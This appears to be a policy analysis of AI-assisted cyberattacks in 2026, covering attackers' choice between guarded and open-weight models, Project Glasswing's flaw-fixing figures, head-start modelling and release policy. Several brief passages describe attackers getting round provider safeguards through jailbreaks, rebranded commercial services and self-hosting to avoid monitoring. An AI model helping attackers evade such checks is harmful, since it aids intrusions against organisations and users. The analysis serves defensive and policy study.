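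Researchers at Hunt.io found the same pair of models in an espionage campaign against governments and financial companies. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to reason about obstacles, rework exploits and create phishing pages. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a campaign against Latin American banks that used Grok, Kimi and Claude. Counts that assign each attacker to either open-weight or guarded models will misclassify cases like these. An attacker with access to both may use an open-weight model for jobs that the stronger model refuses, or to do routine jobs cheaply.

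Many attackers used Claude although DeepSeek V4-Pro costs a small fraction as much to run, so price doesn't seem to determine which model they choose. Those who paid for Claude presumably found it better at the work, or easier to use because Claude Code comes as a finished agent.

Criminal advertising is also an unreliable guide to which models attackers use. Sellers promoted Xanthorox as a custom, self-hosted AI for offensive work, but Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Buyers thought they were getting a private model, but their requests went to companies that could record and block them. Other "custom" models sold on criminal forums may likewise be guarded commercial services with a new name and a jailbreak.

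Open-weight models have appeared in serious attacks. Ezra and Zhang describe an operator who compromised 395 organisations in August 2026 in a campaign that involved one, and this is the best counterexample to Unit 42's unsuccessful agent. State groups use them too. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. The increase may have other causes, such as new orders or more staff. Governments have the hardware to run DeepSeek's weights themselves and strong reasons to keep their targets secret, so if any attackers are self-hosting on a large scale, they are probably state groups.

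### What investigators get to see

Companies that run guarded services can publish cases from their own records, but nobody has such records for self-hosted models. Victims usually see only the effects of an attack, such as a stolen password in use or an unfamiliar program on a server. These effects look much the same whichever model helped, or if none did, so many AI-assisted attacks must have been recorded as ordinary ones.

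The public record could greatly overstate the share of attackers who use guarded services, because providers can detect and publicise them. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use guarded services and 1,000 host their own models. If providers detect and publicise 5% of the first group, and 1% of each group expose themselves by mistake, the public would learn of about 60 attackers who used guarded services and ten who hosted their own models.

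Among the cases here, only the espionage campaign clearly came to light through a provider's monitoring. Unit 42's operator, the Bissa operation and all four of CrowdStrike's groups left servers open, and OALABS's hacker left his logs on someone else's machine. Such discoveries can reveal every model an attacker used, including any that ran on the attacker's own hardware. If attackers hosted their own models as often as they used guarded services, self-hosted models should turn up about as often on exposed servers. In these cases Claude turns up most often, with DeepSeek some way behind. This is modest evidence that commercial models are prominent in the record partly because attackers use them more, and not only because providers keep logs.

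It is only modest because exposed servers are also a biased sample, since they belong to careless people. An attacker who self-hosts to keep requests private is probably also less likely to leave a server open. In the example above, if self-hosting attackers made such mistakes half as often, exposed servers would show two users of guarded services for every one who self-hosted. The most disciplined groups might never appear. Security companies also choose which discoveries to write up, and a well-known name like Claude attracts more readers than an obscure open-weight model.

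The evidence is also limited because many of these attacks relied on models released before June 2026. At that time, guarded services offered a good deal of help and the best open-weight models were weaker than they are now, so attackers had little reason to switch to them. Since then, Anthropic has started to block most offensive work on its public models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has become available to anyone. If both changes affect which models attackers choose, open-weight models should appear more often in attacks that began after the summer, especially those by people without stolen accounts. Too few published cases give both a starting date and an exact model to show whether this has happened.

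## Do the remaining barriers buy defenders useful time?

Open-weight models have been matching guarded ones within months, so the safeguards on a closed model can only delay attackers' access to a new ability. Supporters of guarded release argue that the delay is still worth having, because defenders can use it to repair their software. The argument needs four premises:

1. Guarded models reach a new level of cyber ability first.
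2. Defenders use those models to find and fix flaws, and the fixes reach users in time.
3. Open-weight models of similar ability follow only some months later.
4. Attackers can't get the same ability another way in the meantime.

If all four are true, attackers who later download an equally capable model will find fewer flaws left to exploit, and the delay reduces harm.

Tests in 2026 support the first and third premises, but the lead seems smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. At building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but thinks they miss the most sophisticated ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos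 finds flaws any better than other models.

Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, while many attackers need a working exploit. Safeguards that restrict exploit-building may therefore hinder defenders fairly little, provided defenders can still search their own code. Defenders also never had to wait for a restricted model to do much of the repair work.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

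Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give makers of important software early access to Mythos Preview. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that the project later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

The best evidence that a head start can work comes from the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single release fixed 271 flaws the model had found, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. This work took place months before any open-weight model was as capable as Mythos Preview. Even so, GLM-5.3 successfully attacked every Firefox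 release that Epoch AI tried that autumn.

Few other partners have published so much detail. Outsiders can only follow Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Openwall (2026) preserves Anthropic's figures from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives newer ones on its disclosure dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
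| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were overloaded, some patches appear without an announcement, and most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. The last reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because their 90 days ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to these flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch in November. Some may not need one, because Anthropic had passed on many reports unchecked, at maintainers'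 request.

Many flaws also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. The other 4,100 or so include some duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. Roughly 28,000 more candidate flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported directly.

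The security company VulnCheck, which tracks flaws that attackers use, is much harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Those numbers come from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over about the same two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that it is partly right and partly based on a misreading. VulnCheck's complaint that few flaws have been fixed holds with either figure.

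The quality of the reports also matters, since a maintainer has to read each one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity.

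Anthropic's advertised accuracy of 94.2% is compatible with results like these. That figure is the share of reviewed findings that outside firms judged to be real. It includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix, and reporting those doesn't make anyone safer.

VulnCheck also criticises the number of duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Duplicates waste maintainers' time and show that other people can find the same flaws. An attacker might find them too, so a confirmed flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it waits in a queue.

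Defenders fix flaws much faster when they own the code they are searching. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort on Anthropic's own systems. These organisations can assign paid engineers to make repairs, whereas a volunteer maintainer may have to choose between dozens of reports.

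### From a fix to a protected user

A flaw counts as patched once the maintainers release a repair, but users stay exposed until they install it. Tenable (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's latest survey of data breaches.

According to Anthropic, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Adding the median of 43 days for installation gives about two months, well within the four and a half months that Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Mythos 5. If a maintainer uses the full 90 days, the total is 133 days, almost the whole interval. Both totals start from when somebody reports the flaw, and half of users would take longer than 43 days to install the patch. The two-week average is also a poor guide to flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

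Releasing a fix can help attackers too, as Epoch AI's Firefox attacks showed. Google attributes the growth in exploitation during 2026 mainly to flaws that already had patches (Greig, 2026, *Google*). An adviser at the security company Recorded Future said that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours to 24 (Carrier Management, 2026).

If attackers need a day to exploit a flaw after its fix is released and a typical organisation needs 43 days to install the fix, that organisation can be exposed for about six weeks to an attack that the fix made easier. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, so most fixes never cause this problem. But installing fixes promptly matters more when a campaign produces thousands of them at once, and a user who updates late could be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

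### Whom does withholding delay?

The fourth premise, that attackers have no other route to the ability, is weakest for well-resourced attackers, who might steal a model's weights, buy access through a middleman, or train their own model on a guarded model's answers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers, and a large population of ordinary defenders.

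In Commey's model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute for the withheld model. If a group's rate of success is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

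At these rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the weights immediately would therefore increase defenders' access a year later by more than it would increase sophisticated attackers' access. But opportunistic attackers have hardly any other way to get the ability, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. Releasing the weights is the better policy only if the help to defenders outweighs the gains to both kinds of attacker and the disadvantage of being unable to withdraw the weights.

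Commey compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Each policy is best for some values of the model's inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the ranges Commey allows. Commey also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that the rates are constant and independent, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Real substitutes are often adequate for some tasks but not others, as GLM-5.3's uneven scores show.

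The model is most useful for judging how long a head start has to be. Early access gives selected defenders an exclusive advantage only if they have their protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose defenders complete this work at a constant rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years. The chance that a given defender finishes in time is then

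μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. Commey's baseline of 0.95 gives the following results.

| Average time defenders need | Head start of two weeks | Head start of 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20% | 80% |
| 6 months | 7% | 45% |
| 1 year | 4% | 27% |

The present lag would be of considerable value to defenders who need about two months, the faster of the two estimates above, but those who need a year would mostly be too late. A longer lag wouldn't fully solve this, because sophisticated attackers keep looking for substitutes. However long it lasted, defenders who need a year would finish first only about half the time.

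### The dispute over open release

Supporters of caution stress that nobody can undo a release, so releasing weights too early is harder to correct than releasing them too late. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that AISI and a US government agency have both recognised restricting frontier open-weight releases as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for acting on this. Zhang also takes early polling of experts to suggest that AI may favour attackers over defenders, at least in the short term.

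On 17 August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested at the time that such alarm might be excessive, because Kimi K3 had done poorly in the July exploit test. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since done much better than Kimi K3, so its results are no longer a good reason to doubt the warning.

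In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. They called on organisations to prepare. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users. Uren wants governments to put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems.

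Uren's advice on defence is sound whether or not safeguards work, but delaying attackers can still be useful. Even if they are certain to get an ability eventually, a five-month delay helps anyone who can install the relevant fixes in that time.

Z.ai presents open release as a service to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes the company saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make defenders less dependent on a handful of closed providers. This matters most to defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI would be slow to vet or might never approve.

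How much a small defender gains from an open-weight model depends on the task. Such a model can help a company investigate an intrusion, as it did at Hugging Face. But a clinic or a school writes little of its own software, so it benefits less from a model that finds flaws than from a supplier that fixes them and updates that install automatically. Free scanning also doesn't require open weights, since Anthropic now offers open-source maintainers a similar service with its closed models.

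Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He expected more incidents, but thought the effect would be "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, and noted that little had visibly changed in the month or so since people could download it.

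A quiet September with GLM-5.3 available is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. By September, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws with its help. If that head start worked, GLM-5.3 should have caused less disruption than an open release of Mythos Preview would have in April. GLM-5.3 was also weaker at building exploits, and attackers had had only a month to adopt it.

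Some people called October's wave of critical flaws and reported hacks "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and stresses that he is no cyber expert. He doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still expects people to muddle through, partly because a working exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a page that uses it.

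Lambert and Brockman disagree less than their tone suggests. Both expect acceleration, but they differ over how much of it society can absorb, which depends on how fast defenders can respond.

### More recorded flaws, more exploited flaws

Most publicly known flaws receive an entry in a register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

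A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Glasswing accounts for very little of it directly, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 entries. Some of the increase is just better record-keeping. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) discusses a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 entries, which attributed the rise to changes in reporting as well as AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that two organisations had been filling in old records. The year's total passed the 66,000 forecast well before mid-November.

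Recorded flaws do damage only when attackers exploit them, and VulnCheck puts the share exploited at a steady 1.4% or so. At that rate, doubling the total from 48,150 to 100,222 also doubles the number of exploited flaws defenders have to deal with, from about 670 to about 1,400.

The true increase is probably smaller than a doubling, because exploited flaws equaled a larger share of new entries in 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of new entries, down from 1.9% a year earlier. If half of 2025's entries appeared in the first half of that year, 1.9% of them would be about 460, so the number of exploited flaws rose by roughly 8%. The rise since then looks steeper. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in all of 2025, and if the share was still 1.4%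 in mid-November, the total for 2026 so far would be about 1,400.

Other counts also disagree about the trend. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's figures also cover July and August and come from a different set of cases, so both counts could be right if exploitation sped up over the summer.

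Attackers have so far exploited AI-found flaws no more often than others. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of AI-found flaws let an outsider run code on the victim's machine. But attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's data, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

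VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws from Anthropic's programme and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without the programme. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against hundreds.

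### What policy could change

The main proposals act on different barriers, and some of them do nothing to attackers' models at all.

| Measure | What it makes harder for attackers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Getting the ability early | Z.ai's delay lasted only two weeks |
| Testing before release | Nothing, unless the result leads to a delay or a change | Developers can ignore a bad result |
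| Filtered training data | Getting the ability from the released model | Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 |
| Checks by hosting companies | Using a large model unnoticed | Self-hosting avoids them |
| Trusted access for more defenders | Finding flaws that nobody has repaired | Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle |
| Faster patching | Using any known flaw, with any model | Many users install updates late |

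Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing the weights was too short for much repair work. A maintainer who heard about a flaw on the first day and took the average two weeks to patch it would have finished just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install the patch. The delay also didn't keep the model from the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API at launch, although Axios describes controlled access for selected security partners. The delay did give Z.ai a chance to test the model and change its safeguards while it still could.

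A delay of several months would be more useful by Commey's formula, but a developer that waited alone would lose customers to rivals. A rule binding all developers could remove that disadvantage. However, one country's rule would not bind developers elsewhere, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

Current law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. Zhang cites California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish how they govern and reduce risks, and the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation and transparency. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk, whether or not the weights are open. Neither law sets a level of cyber ability above which weights must stay closed. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways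 to regulate open models.

Chinese guidance also relies on cooperation. According to Tse and colleagues, the national standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. Their framework, which Z.ai helped write, advises developers to set a lower danger threshold for acting on test results if they plan to release the weights. The framework is voluntary, so its value depends on whether any developer delays a popular model because of it.

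Requirements for hosting companies might be easier to enforce than limits on downloads. Relatively few firms have the hardware to serve the largest models, and a government can inspect or fine a firm within its jurisdiction. These requirements would matter less as smaller models improve, and criminals could still rent machines or use a host abroad.

Anthropic widened its trusted access in October 2026 (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) cites experts who think repair remains the bottleneck. Access helps most when it goes to people who can fix what they find. Giving it to thousands of outside researchers could simply send more reports to the same tired volunteers, unless the reports come with tested repairs or money for the work.

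Anthropic also plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. This puts more pressure on software makers and gives attackers less time to find an unfixed flaw. If a software maker misses the deadline, however, attackers may learn the details before a fix exists.

Defenders can also rely less on any single patch. In its May update, Anthropic recommended safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs alongside faster updates. After several researchers escaped Firefox's protections by a similar route, Mozilla's engineers changed the browser's design to block that route instead of fixing each flaw separately. When Mozilla later used AI models to search the browser for flaws, the models tried that route many times and failed.
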